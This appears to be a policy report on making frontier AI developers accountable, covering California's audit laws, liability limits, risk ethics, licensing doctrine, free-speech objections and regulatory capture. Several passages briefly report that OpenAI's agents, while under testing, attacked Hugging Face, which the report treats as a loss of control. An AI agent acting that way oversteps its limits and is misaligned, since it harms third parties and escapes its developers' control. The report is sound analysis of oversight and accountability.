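AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not take audits in which they have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the Attorney General. According to Mondaq, every report must describe the limits of the audit and any measures to fix the problems it found, and the auditor must keep its records for ten years. Those records could help victims who sue years later.

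The company under review may still choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 lets verification organizations charge market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

#### Carrying out the laws

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom brought forward some of their deadlines. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. It must set up the registry of auditors by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

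The order also asked for advice on stronger laws, including one requiring large developers to host auditors in their laboratories. In November, Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations would make independent testing compulsory, license the auditors, and let state officials shut down a dangerous system if its developer refused to act. The panel also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

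CalMatters listed no changes to liability among the recommendations. But mandatory audits would make SB 813's provision on lawsuits much more important, since every large developer could present an audit in court. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the Legislature on incident reporting and a shutdown power, and lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December.

### Harms too large for any court

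After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim or pay one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a company no reason to prevent extinction in particular. Smaller catastrophes raise a similar problem, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing ten million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the total loss would be $100 trillion and the expected loss $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is no more than $100 million, a hundredth of the expected loss. This gap is a good reason to control catastrophic risks before a release, but it doesn't justify barring lawsuits over smaller harms, which companies can pay for.

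**Compulsory insurance** is one way to make liability work better. An insurer would charge more to cover a dangerous model, and might inspect the company's safeguards first. However, an insurer that covers losses up to $10 billion has no reason to charge for the risk of larger ones. Even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover those, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus. In 2024, the researcher Cristian Trout proposed that the government cover the uninsurable losses and charge developers fees based on the risk. Developers would then pay for the risk in advance, but the government would have to estimate it, and no fee would compensate the victims if humanity went extinct.

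**Punitive damages for near misses** would make companies pay for disasters that could have happened. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Suppose one kind of failure causes a thousand accidents costing $10 million each for every catastrophe, and the catastrophe costs $1 trillion more than anyone could pay. A court could add $1 billion to the damages for each accident, so that over a thousand accidents companies would pay the $1 trillion that could not be collected after a catastrophe.

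The Hugging Face attack resembles the cases Weil had in mind, because it did limited damage but came from a loss of control that could have been much worse. His proposal would require large changes in the law. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, while the award in this example would be a hundred times. Judges would also need to know how many accidents occur for each catastrophe, which is as hard to estimate as the risk itself. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

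**Strict liability** would make a developer pay for harm its model caused even if the developer had been careful. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Under the Restatement, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Frontier developers' own warnings are evidence of such a risk, but courts might decide that using AI is too common to qualify, unless they considered only the training and release of frontier models.

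Under strict liability, a presumption of care would no longer help a developer, because whether the developer took care would not matter. In the cyberattack example, the power company would only have to show that the model caused the damage and that the criminals' part in the attack did not excuse the developer. It would not need to find out about the rejected safeguard. Strict liability would also make developers consider risks that no jury could have called unreasonable, including those a licensing authority had knowingly allowed. But it would not increase what a company can pay, so a legislature would have to combine it with compulsory insurance to protect the victims of very large accidents.

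## When does a statute turn a company's risk into a public decision?

A statute turns a company's risk into a public decision if lawmakers have considered the possible catastrophe themselves and set the terms on which companies may risk it. A law that told a new agency to license "safe" models would probably be constitutional in the United States, but it would leave the agency's officials to decide how much risk the public must bear.

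The argument that a license can authorize a risk has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody may impose a grave risk on other people without a justification that those people could accept.
2. A frontier developer cannot get individual consent from everyone its models endanger.
3. An elected legislature can decide on their behalf whether to accept the risk, and on what terms.
4. A license applies the legislature's decision to a particular company or model.
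5. Therefore, a company that keeps to its license imposes only risks that the public has accepted.

### Why a grave risk needs a justification

People constantly endanger one another, so it is not obvious that every risk needs a justification. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. Counting every chance would forbid driving or flying a plane over a town, but a man could play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger if only harm that is certain counted. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff (2012) surveyed the proposed answers in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* and found serious difficulties with the main ones. Rules that require consent tend to forbid too much, and rules that weigh costs against benefits tend to permit too much.

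Suppose a factory would save each of 100 million customers $10 but would expose a town of 1,000 people to a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them die. The expected loss is one life. If a regulator values a life at $10 million, the $1 billion in savings is a hundred times the expected harm, and a regulator who only compares totals would approve the factory. The townspeople could still reasonably ask why they should bear all the danger for other people's savings.

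In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson proposed a rule between these extremes. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override that right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly fits this rule, since each driver endangers the others and nearly everyone benefits from the roads.

Frontier AI fits Hansson's rule less well. A farmer in Iowa who never uses a chatbot might one day benefit from a drug designed with the help of AI. But she cannot impose a comparable risk on the developer, and its shareholders will get far more of the profit. An extinction would kill the executives too, which makes the danger more equal but not the rewards. The rule doesn't forbid frontier AI, but it requires a better justification than a large total benefit, because the farmer must also have a reason to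 accept the arrangement.

### Why impossible consent is not enough

Requiring every person's consent to a release would be unworkable. The United States has about 340 million people, so if one in a million objected, about 340 people could each block the release, and any of them could demand a large payment to agree.

But a developer is not entitled to go ahead without consent, even if getting it from everyone is impractical. Researchers who want to test a drug on a million people are not allowed to skip the consent forms just because a million signatures would be too hard to collect. They run a smaller trial or none at all. A developer could likewise choose not to build the model.

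A ban also affects everyone without their consent. If a forbidden model would have helped cure a disease, the patients are harmed by a decision they never agreed to. Many people think it is worse to impose a danger than to withhold a benefit, so allowing a model and banning it are not equal. But either choice binds the whole society, which is a good reason to make it collectively.

Nozick also considered letting people take risks if they compensate those they harm. He recognized that compensation cannot make up for death, or for the fear people feel beforehand. For a catastrophe that would kill most of its victims, it cannot replace a decision made in advance.

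### When a legislature can decide for everyone

Lawmakers have a better claim than a company's managers to decide which risks the public will live with, because they debate in public, voters can replace them, and they can change their minds when the public does. *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (Kersten 2012) recounts how the German parliament voted 513 to 79, after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, to speed up the country's exit from nuclear power. The law closed eight plants at once and set dates through 2022 for the rest. An ethics commission had concluded that the risks of nuclear power were the same as before, but that more people now saw them as real. That change is relevant to which risks a public is willing to live with, though an engineer might find it a poor reason to close a plant.

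Majority rule is fair partly because the losers can win later. Germans who opposed nuclear power when the country passed its Atomic Energy Act in 1959 could keep campaigning, and their side eventually won. No later election could reverse a decision that led to human extinction. That is a reason to demand a much lower limit on the extinction risk lawmakers can accept, or to require more than a bare majority to accept it.

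A majority also cannot speak for everyone. A legislature could not fairly vote to put all the danger on one unpopular city, and Congress does not represent foreigners or future generations, whom an AI catastrophe could also kill.

### What a license adds

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, two law professors, argued in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024) that some AI systems should be unlawful by default. Before release, a developer would have to show that its system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purposes were legitimate. They see licensing as justification given in advance, which fits the argument for authorization because the developer has to give its reasons while somebody can still refuse a license.

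However, the developer gives those reasons to an official, who can accept them on the public's behalf only if the public's representatives have given her some idea of what is good enough. They have largely done so for discrimination, through decades of civil rights law, but no comparable body of law settles what chance of mass death a software company may impose. If a licensing statute doesn't answer that question, the official who licenses a frontier model under it has to decide the answer herself.

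### Two nuclear rulings from 1978

Courts have had to consider how much of such a decision a legislature must make itself. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed an appeals court that had sent decisions to license two nuclear plants back to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978). Justice William Rehnquist wrote in the Court's *Vermont Yankee* opinion that nuclear energy might or might not prove cheap and safe, but that Congress had chosen "to at least try" it. Judges reviewing a license could not reopen that choice, and it was up to Congress or the states to decide whether it had been a mistake. To grant a permit, the commission needed reasonable assurance that the plant could operate "without undue risk", and the Court did not require Congress to say how much risk was undue. The ruling supports the premise that a legislature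 can make the basic choice for everyone, but it gives little guidance on how detailed that choice must be.

Four months later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge by the owner of a farm less than a mile from a planned reactor at Kalkar. *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) held that nuclear power affects citizens so deeply that only parliament may decide whether to permit it, and that parliament must also enact the licensing rules. Yet the court upheld an act that required every precaution necessary under current science and left officials to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable. The chance of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it had to be. Parliament did not have to declare that it accepted the reactor's risks, since it was politically responsible for them anyway, but it might have to reconsider if circumstances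 changed. Some "residual risk" would always remain because human knowledge is limited. According to Winter's *Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, the court expected citizens to accept this risk as "socially adequate".

#### Who decides which risks are residual?

German officials, experts and judges have since moved the boundary of residual risk several times. Winter reports that the worst kind of accident, a core meltdown combined with a leak in the containment, counted as residual because experts put its likelihood below about one in a million per reactor per year. After Chernobyl, experts accepted that such an accident was more likely than they had assumed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest administrative court, ruled that terrorism against nuclear plants was not a residual risk, so operators had to take precautions.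 The court's *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021) then allowed officials to treat a deliberate air crash as residual when it threatened only the storage areas of a decommissioned plant. Each of these decisions may have been sensible, but they show that a parliament can approve a technology once and leave other people to decide for the next fifty years which dangers the public must accept.

In a later case, a German citizen living in Zurich wanted her government to intervene against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because she feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint, but stated the rule that a scientific project may go ahead only if current knowledge practically excludes an "apocalyptic" outcome. If experts seriously discuss a way the disaster could happen, or cannot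 fully rule one out, the state must take suitable precautions and must not take part in the project itself. Citizens must bear only the uncertainty that lies beyond reasonable doubt. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the complainant lost because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. Most physicists regarded her scenario as disproved, and the few who took it seriously claimed only that nobody had refuted it.

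Under the German rule, a government could hardly call the extinction risk from frontier AI residual and tell citizens to bear it. Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and the company warned investors about existential risk. Computer scientists disagree about how likely such a disaster is, but they have described in some detail how it might happen.

American courts would not impose a similar rule on Congress. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not oblige the government to protect people from private violence. Congress may therefore ignore, accept or forbid the risk, and the courts will mainly ask how clearly it has delegated its authority.

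### How much may Congress leave to an agency?

Courts have required little of Congress when it delegates decisions to agencies. Since *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), Congress has been free to give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since the 1930s. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it upheld an instruction to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", even though the statute gave no numerical limit. It applied the same test in 2025 when it upheld a telephone subsidy program. A statute telling an agency to license safe models would probably pass as well. But the Court also said in *Whitman* that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, and the power to block an entire industry's most advanced products is considerable.

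Rehnquist wanted a stricter test. In 1980, two years after *Vermont Yankee*, the Court considered a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. The statute told officials to protect workers "to the extent feasible". Rehnquist thought Congress had used those words to avoid choosing between workers' lives and employers' costs, and that the Constitution required it to choose. No other justice joined his opinion. The leading opinion instead supplied some of the guidance Congress had left out, by reading the statute to cover only significant risks. It said a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be.

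A different rule, the major questions doctrine, applies when an agency claims a very large power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. The Department of Commerce would therefore risk losing in court if it based a licensing system on an old trade or defense statute. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law.

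Even a new law might not settle whether officials can refuse to license frontier models. Suppose Congress orders a department to license safe models, and the department decides that no frontier model can be proven safe with current science. It refuses every application for ten years. The companies would argue that Congress had created a license and that the department had turned it into a moratorium, a far bigger step. A court might well agree unless the statute clearly told officials to refuse when the evidence was inadequate.

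In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. For the previous forty years, federal courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, and a judge would now decide what "imminent" covers without deferring to the Secretary. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, in which case courts check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons. But if lawmakers are vague by accident, the decision about catastrophic risk could pass from Congress to officials and then to judges, whom voters cannot remove.

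### What does "license safe models" decide?

If a statute requires frontier models to be safe but sets no risk limit, two honest officials could apply it very differently. One might consider a model safe if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, and the other only if it is below 1 in 10 million. The first would tolerate 10,000 times as much risk as the second, and neither would be disobeying Congress. Congress would have required someone to examine frontier models, which has some value, but it would have left officials to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

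More specific clauses would transfer less of it:

| Instruction to the authority | What Congress has decided | What it has left to officials |
|---|---|---|
| License safe models | That models need permission | What counts as safe |
| License a model if its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | That companies may trade benefits against mass death | How to value each side, and whose benefits count |
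| Refuse a model with more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people | How much danger one model may pose | How to estimate the danger, and what to do when estimates differ |
| The same, with a limit on all models combined, and refusal if the upper estimate exceeds either limit | The total danger, and who bears the uncertainty | How to estimate the danger |

The *Certified Safe* proposal would leave much to officials, because the regulator would write the requirements for each model. The Sanders–Casar bill would leave them somewhat less, because Congress itself would rule out superintelligence.

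Legislatures have good reasons to leave some of the work to officials. The Federal Constitutional Court argued in *Kalkar* that rigid safety rules could make people less safe, because technical knowledge changes faster than statutes, and that the executive is better equipped to keep adjusting them. Yoshua Bengio made a similar argument about AI to the Senate. The argument is strong for letting experts choose the tests but weaker for letting them decide how much risk the public should accept, since expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to judge how many deaths a new drug is worth.

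Nuclear power has not met the strictest version of this demand either, because Congress did not write a numerical risk limit into the Atomic Energy Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986, when it said that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of sudden accidental death. But Congress knew roughly how bad an accident could be much earlier. In 1957, an Atomic Energy Commission study estimated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress still voted to continue later that year, when it passed the Price–Anderson Act, which capped liability for accidents.

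AI legislation could do better without requiring lawmakers to become risk analysts. Congress could order the agency to recommend a limit, explain the evidence and describe the alternatives. Congress would then vote on the limit. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill already uses a joint resolution for changes to its definition of advanced AI. Lawmakers would need to hold hearings and be free to amend the limit. If they could only approve the agency's recommendation, they might do so without scrutiny.

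### The First Amendment objection

Opponents could also argue that Congress cannot require permission at all, because the First Amendment forbids the government to license speech. Requiring a license to publish programmers' code or a model's text could resemble the old systems in which printers needed a censor's approval, a requirement that courts call a prior restraint.

The best precedent for this objection concerns encryption. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but federal rules classed it as a weapon and required him to get a license to export it. He argued that computer code communicates ideas. A federal district court agreed, and so did an appeals panel in 1999, at least for source code, the version that people write and read. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so that opinion is not binding.

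Mark and Scher reply that a model's weights are different from its training algorithms. Engineers read and discuss the algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They compare weights to the machine-readable form of a program, which instructs a computer and conveys nothing to a person. On this view, the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. Mark and Scher start from the position that restricting dangerous models is in the public interest, but they concede that the Constitution probably protects a model's output when someone uses it to express an idea, just as it protects a painting and not only the brush strokes.

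A developer might argue that a language model's function is to produce expression, so the government cannot restrict one without restricting the other. Courts have dealt with mixed cases by asking what the government is trying to regulate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. A rule against models that help people make pathogens has a similar aim. Courts should strike down a rule against models that criticize the president, because it would be aimed at expression. Few cases address whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were protected, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

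If courts treated a release as speech, the licensing procedure would matter a great deal. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censor must act quickly and prove in court that the film is unprotected. Applying this rule to AI would move the burden of proof from the developer back to officials. The Supreme Court is more lenient when officials do not judge the content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it allowed the city to require permits for large events in parks, as long as its standards were clear enough to guide officials and allow court review.

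Mark and Scher expect model licensing to survive a First Amendment challenge as an administrative restraint. They are more doubtful about laws that would classify AI research as secret, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Their prediction about licensing seems reasonable for a company selling access to a model on its own servers, but less convincing for a university group that publishes its weights and code together. In both cases, "safe" would be a risky standard, since an official could use it to punish a company for its politics. The First Amendment therefore gives Congress another reason to specify in the statute what would justify refusing a license.

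### Five conditions for authorization

The argument and the cases suggest five conditions that a licensing law should meet before anyone calls a licensed risk a public decision. The list is this report's own, and no court has adopted it. It is stricter than constitutional law in either country, because a statute can be valid even if it shows little sign that lawmakers considered the danger.

1. **The legislature addressed the catastrophic risk itself.** The statute should name the harm, settle whether benefits can justify it, and either set a limit or require a later vote on one. *Kalkar* asked for less, since the judges did not make parliament declare that it accepted the risk. But the reactor there was a single prototype, and a frontier model can reach millions of users within days. Political responsibility is also a weak safeguard if voters never learned what their representatives had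 accepted.

2. **The authority can refuse a license, and revoke it in time.** If officials must approve every applicant, the company has made the decision. Timing matters too. Winter describes how German plants received permits in stages, for the site, the building and the machinery. By the time a plant was finished, officials could not simply refuse to let it operate. They first had to withdraw the earlier permits and compensate the owner, unless the plant had become a significant danger. An AI statute should state that permission to train a model creates no right to release it. It should also allow immediate suspension. The Administrative Procedure Act normally gives license holders notice and a chance to correct a violation first, with exceptions for willful conduct and public safety, and a model can do a great deal of harm during a notice period. Revocation may still be expensive. The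 Federal Constitutional Court's *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016) upheld most of Germany's faster nuclear exit, but the judges also protected some of the companies' investments, and the government later agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

3. **The authority gives its reasons in public, and people can challenge them.** A justification that the farmer in Iowa never hears is not one she can accept or reject. Congress would have to write this into the law, because after *Vermont Yankee* judges may not add procedures of their own. The appeals court in that case had wanted a safety committee to explain its concerns in terms a layperson could understand, and the Supreme Court found nothing in the statutes that required it. An AI law should require a plain explanation of each approval, with secret annexes for details that would help an attacker. It should also let people outside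 the industry submit evidence and go to court before a release. This would cause delay, and some groups would use it only for that purpose, so the law would need deadlines for objections.

4. **People whom a licensed model injures keep a remedy.** Accepting a risk is different from giving up compensation if things go wrong. A town that votes for a dam does not thereby agree to pay for its own flooded houses. If Congress limits lawsuits, it should guarantee compensation in some other way, as it did for nuclear accidents. No remedy can help the victims of an extinction, so for that risk the other conditions have to carry the weight.

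5. **The people exposed to the risk have representatives in the decision.** A legislature can speak only for those it represents. American voters elect Congress, so an act of Congress has a fair claim to speak for them, although some will have voted for the losing side and children cannot vote at all. The claim is weaker if the authority hears mainly from developers. Congress could reserve seats on the licensing board for members without ties to the industry, or pay an independent advocate to argue the public's side in each case. Neither measure would give a voice to people in other countries, who would face the same danger from an American model and have no vote in American elections.

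## When does a license only ratify what companies have already decided?

A licensing law could formally meet all five conditions and still leave the real decision with the companies, even if no one takes a bribe or breaks the law. By the time a company applies, officials may find it too hard to refuse, know little beyond what the company has told them, or have come to see the risk as the company does. The license then ratifies the company's choice, and the public may trust the model more than it should.

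Critics of licensing usually run several mechanisms together here. They are worth separating, because each has its own evidence and its own remedy.

### Refusal gets harder once the money is spent

A company that asks for approval just before a release has already trained the model, rented the computers and told investors what to expect. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Anthropic would therefore owe an average of roughly $41 billion a year even if officials blocked every new model. The same article warned that once pension funds and index funds hold the shares, a large group of investors will oppose any slowdown.

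Early spending can also change the outcome even when officials feel no pressure. Suppose a model would cost $5 billion to train, bring $20 billion in benefits once released and cause $17 billion in expected harm. Before training, the benefits minus the training cost come to $15 billion, which is less than the harm, so an authority that weighs one against the other should refuse. After training, the $5 billion is gone whatever officials decide. The $20 billion in benefits now exceeds the $17 billion in harm, so by the same test they should approve. A company that expects to be refused could therefore get approval by spending the money first.

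The simplest remedy is to require permission before training. An authority that only reviews releases could announce that it will judge each model as if the training money were still unspent. Common Dreams called for requiring frontier developers to get a federal license before selling shares to the public, and for a power to pause development that no computing contract could override. It pointed out that Congress has required railroads and electric utilities to get regulators' approval before issuing securities.

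Regulators in other fields do refuse approval late in development. In 2024 the FDA declined to approve an MDMA-based treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another trial, although the developer had already completed two large ones. Drug investors know this can happen and plan for it. An AI company could also use its computers for other work, such as running its existing models, so a refusal would not waste the whole $41 billion a year.

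The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, and electricity customers paid much of the bill. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that residents could not evacuate safely after an accident, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission still granted a full operating license in 1989. The plant never ran commercially because New York State had struck a deal with the utility to close it.

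### Officials know what the company tells them

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, which in AI usually means the dominant companies. It cites Thomas Metcalf's argument that the industry is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) similarly complains that governments have lost their own capability and treat large technology companies as impartial experts.

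The FAA, the regulator that AI proposals most often copy, has had this problem. It lets Boeing employees carry out much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. The FAA certified the 737 MAX without fully understanding software that relied on a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after that software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the agency's oversight had failed.

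An AI authority would start in a weaker position than the FAA, which has decades of accident investigations. If the company also designs the tests and defines what counts as a dangerous capability, officials can verify its calculations and still miss the danger.

Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that every regulator of a complicated technology depends on the companies that make it. Flying became extremely safe under a system that delegated work to manufacturers, and the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months after the crashes. These defenders would address the dependence by giving officials more staff and better access.

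In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They could notice things that a license application would not reveal.

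Evaluators could also grow close to the companies that host them, so it matters who chooses and pays them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also alleges that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has indirect ties to Anthropic through a funder whose co-founder now works there. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and the allegation does not show that it softened any finding. Still, having a public authority appoint and pay evaluators would remove much of the doubt about their independence.

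### Capture and the exclusion of rivals

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because they can use it to keep competitors out. People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually mean this. Capture can also make rules too weak, and most experts in the best-known study of AI policy worried more about that.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them. In January and February 2024, the lead author held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose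 models. The interviewees saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and named those they thought mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
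| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps most firms out. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that point.

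The study is better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how much influence they have, because the sample was small, the list may have prompted some answers, and there were no AI licensing officials to observe. But some details bear directly on licensing. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Another expected that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. A licensing official who hopes for a job in industry has a reason to avoid a reputation for refusing licenses.

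#### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, gave the fullest version of the worry about rivals in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen, so the only way to prevent misuse is to limit the public to a restricted service. A few companies would keep the full version and could use it to build better models, while any newcomer would need permission to compete. Howard called the licensing board "potentially the most powerful group in the world", since it would decide who could build the world's most powerful technology.

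He preferred to regulate how people use AI. Those who cause harm would be liable, anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks beforehand. He argued that developing a model could not be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face attack shows why it is hard to separate development from use. OpenAI was only testing its agents, so to cover the attack, a law that regulated use would have to count a developer's own tests as use.

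Two of Howard's objections to licensing are also in tension. He argued that it would fail, because people can steal models or train them together over the internet, and that it would dangerously concentrate power. But if almost anyone can get a powerful model, a license does not concentrate much power. He could answer that licensing would stop honest competitors while thieves and governments still got powerful models. That is plausible once training becomes cheap, but less so while a frontier model still needs a huge data center.

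#### Who pays for the rules

R Street, a free-market think tank, describes a subtler way to exclude competitors, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose compliance costs every licensed developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10% for one that takes in $500 million, so the rule might make only the smaller company give up. R Street adds that sincere safety groups can unintentionally help incumbents by persuading lawmakers that the technology needs controls, because industry lobbyists then shape the details.

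Thresholds can spare the smallest firms. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the cost of complying would still burden a challenger just above the thresholds far more than Anthropic. Developers who let anyone download their models could face a bigger problem, because a license that required the ability to withdraw a model would exclude them altogether.

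Both kinds of capture could occur in the same license, because its conditions might be too expensive for a newcomer to meet and still be so vague that no established company ever fails them.

### An official stamp lowers scrutiny and spreads blame

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the term "organized irresponsibility" for the way modern societies produce large dangers for which nobody is held responsible. His typical example was pollution. If several factories release the same chemical, each within its legal limit, a neighbor who falls ill cannot prove which one harmed her, and each owner can truthfully say he obeyed the rules. Beck thought legal limits made this worse because they make a certain amount of poisoning officially normal.

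A licensed AI catastrophe could end the same way. The developer's executives would point to the license, the officials who granted it to the test results, the evaluators to the limits of their contract, and members of Congress to the experts they had put in charge. Each might be right about their own part. Without a license, everyone would at least know that the company's managers had made the decision alone.

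The 2008 financial crisis shows how official recognition can make other people less cautious. American regulators recognized certain credit rating agencies and let banks hold less capital against securities that those agencies rated highly. Many investors relied on these ratings, which the securities' issuers had paid for, and did little checking of their own. The federal commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

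Nobody has yet licensed a frontier model, so there is no direct evidence that an AI license would only ratify what companies have already decided. People on different sides of the debate have feared something similar. Newsom warned in his SB 1047 veto that the bill could create a false sense of security. Amodei warned in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood quotes, that overly prescriptive laws might impose tests that waste time without improving safety, "essentially amounting to 'safety theater'".

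But a license also gives a staff of officials the job of looking for danger and the legal power to demand documents, a power that journalists and nonprofits lack. Congress could also limit the blame-shifting by requiring a named official to sign a public statement of the remaining risk and by keeping the developer liable for harm.

### What the companies have asked for since 2023

Critics often cite the companies' own record as evidence that a license would only ratify their decisions. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for an agency that could license powerful models and revoke those licenses. At a Senate hearing on competition with China on 8 May 2025, a senator asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", which the senator said the European Union had done. Altman called that "disastrous", according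 to a machine transcript on Coconote.

Tech Policy Press reported Altman's answer as opposition to any requirement that developers vet their systems before release, but he did not go that far. He was asked about government approval, and the word "heavy-handed" in the question made it easy to object. But he did not say that he still favored a lighter license. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed NIST to help develop standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). The other three witnesses said yes.

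Asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, but added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid" that regulation "could go too far" (Tech Brew, 2025). He also called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", but a regulator that could never slow a company down could not refuse it a license.

OpenAI changed its position again after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Such rules need not include a license, so a company can support compulsory testing and incident reports while keeping the final decision on each release.

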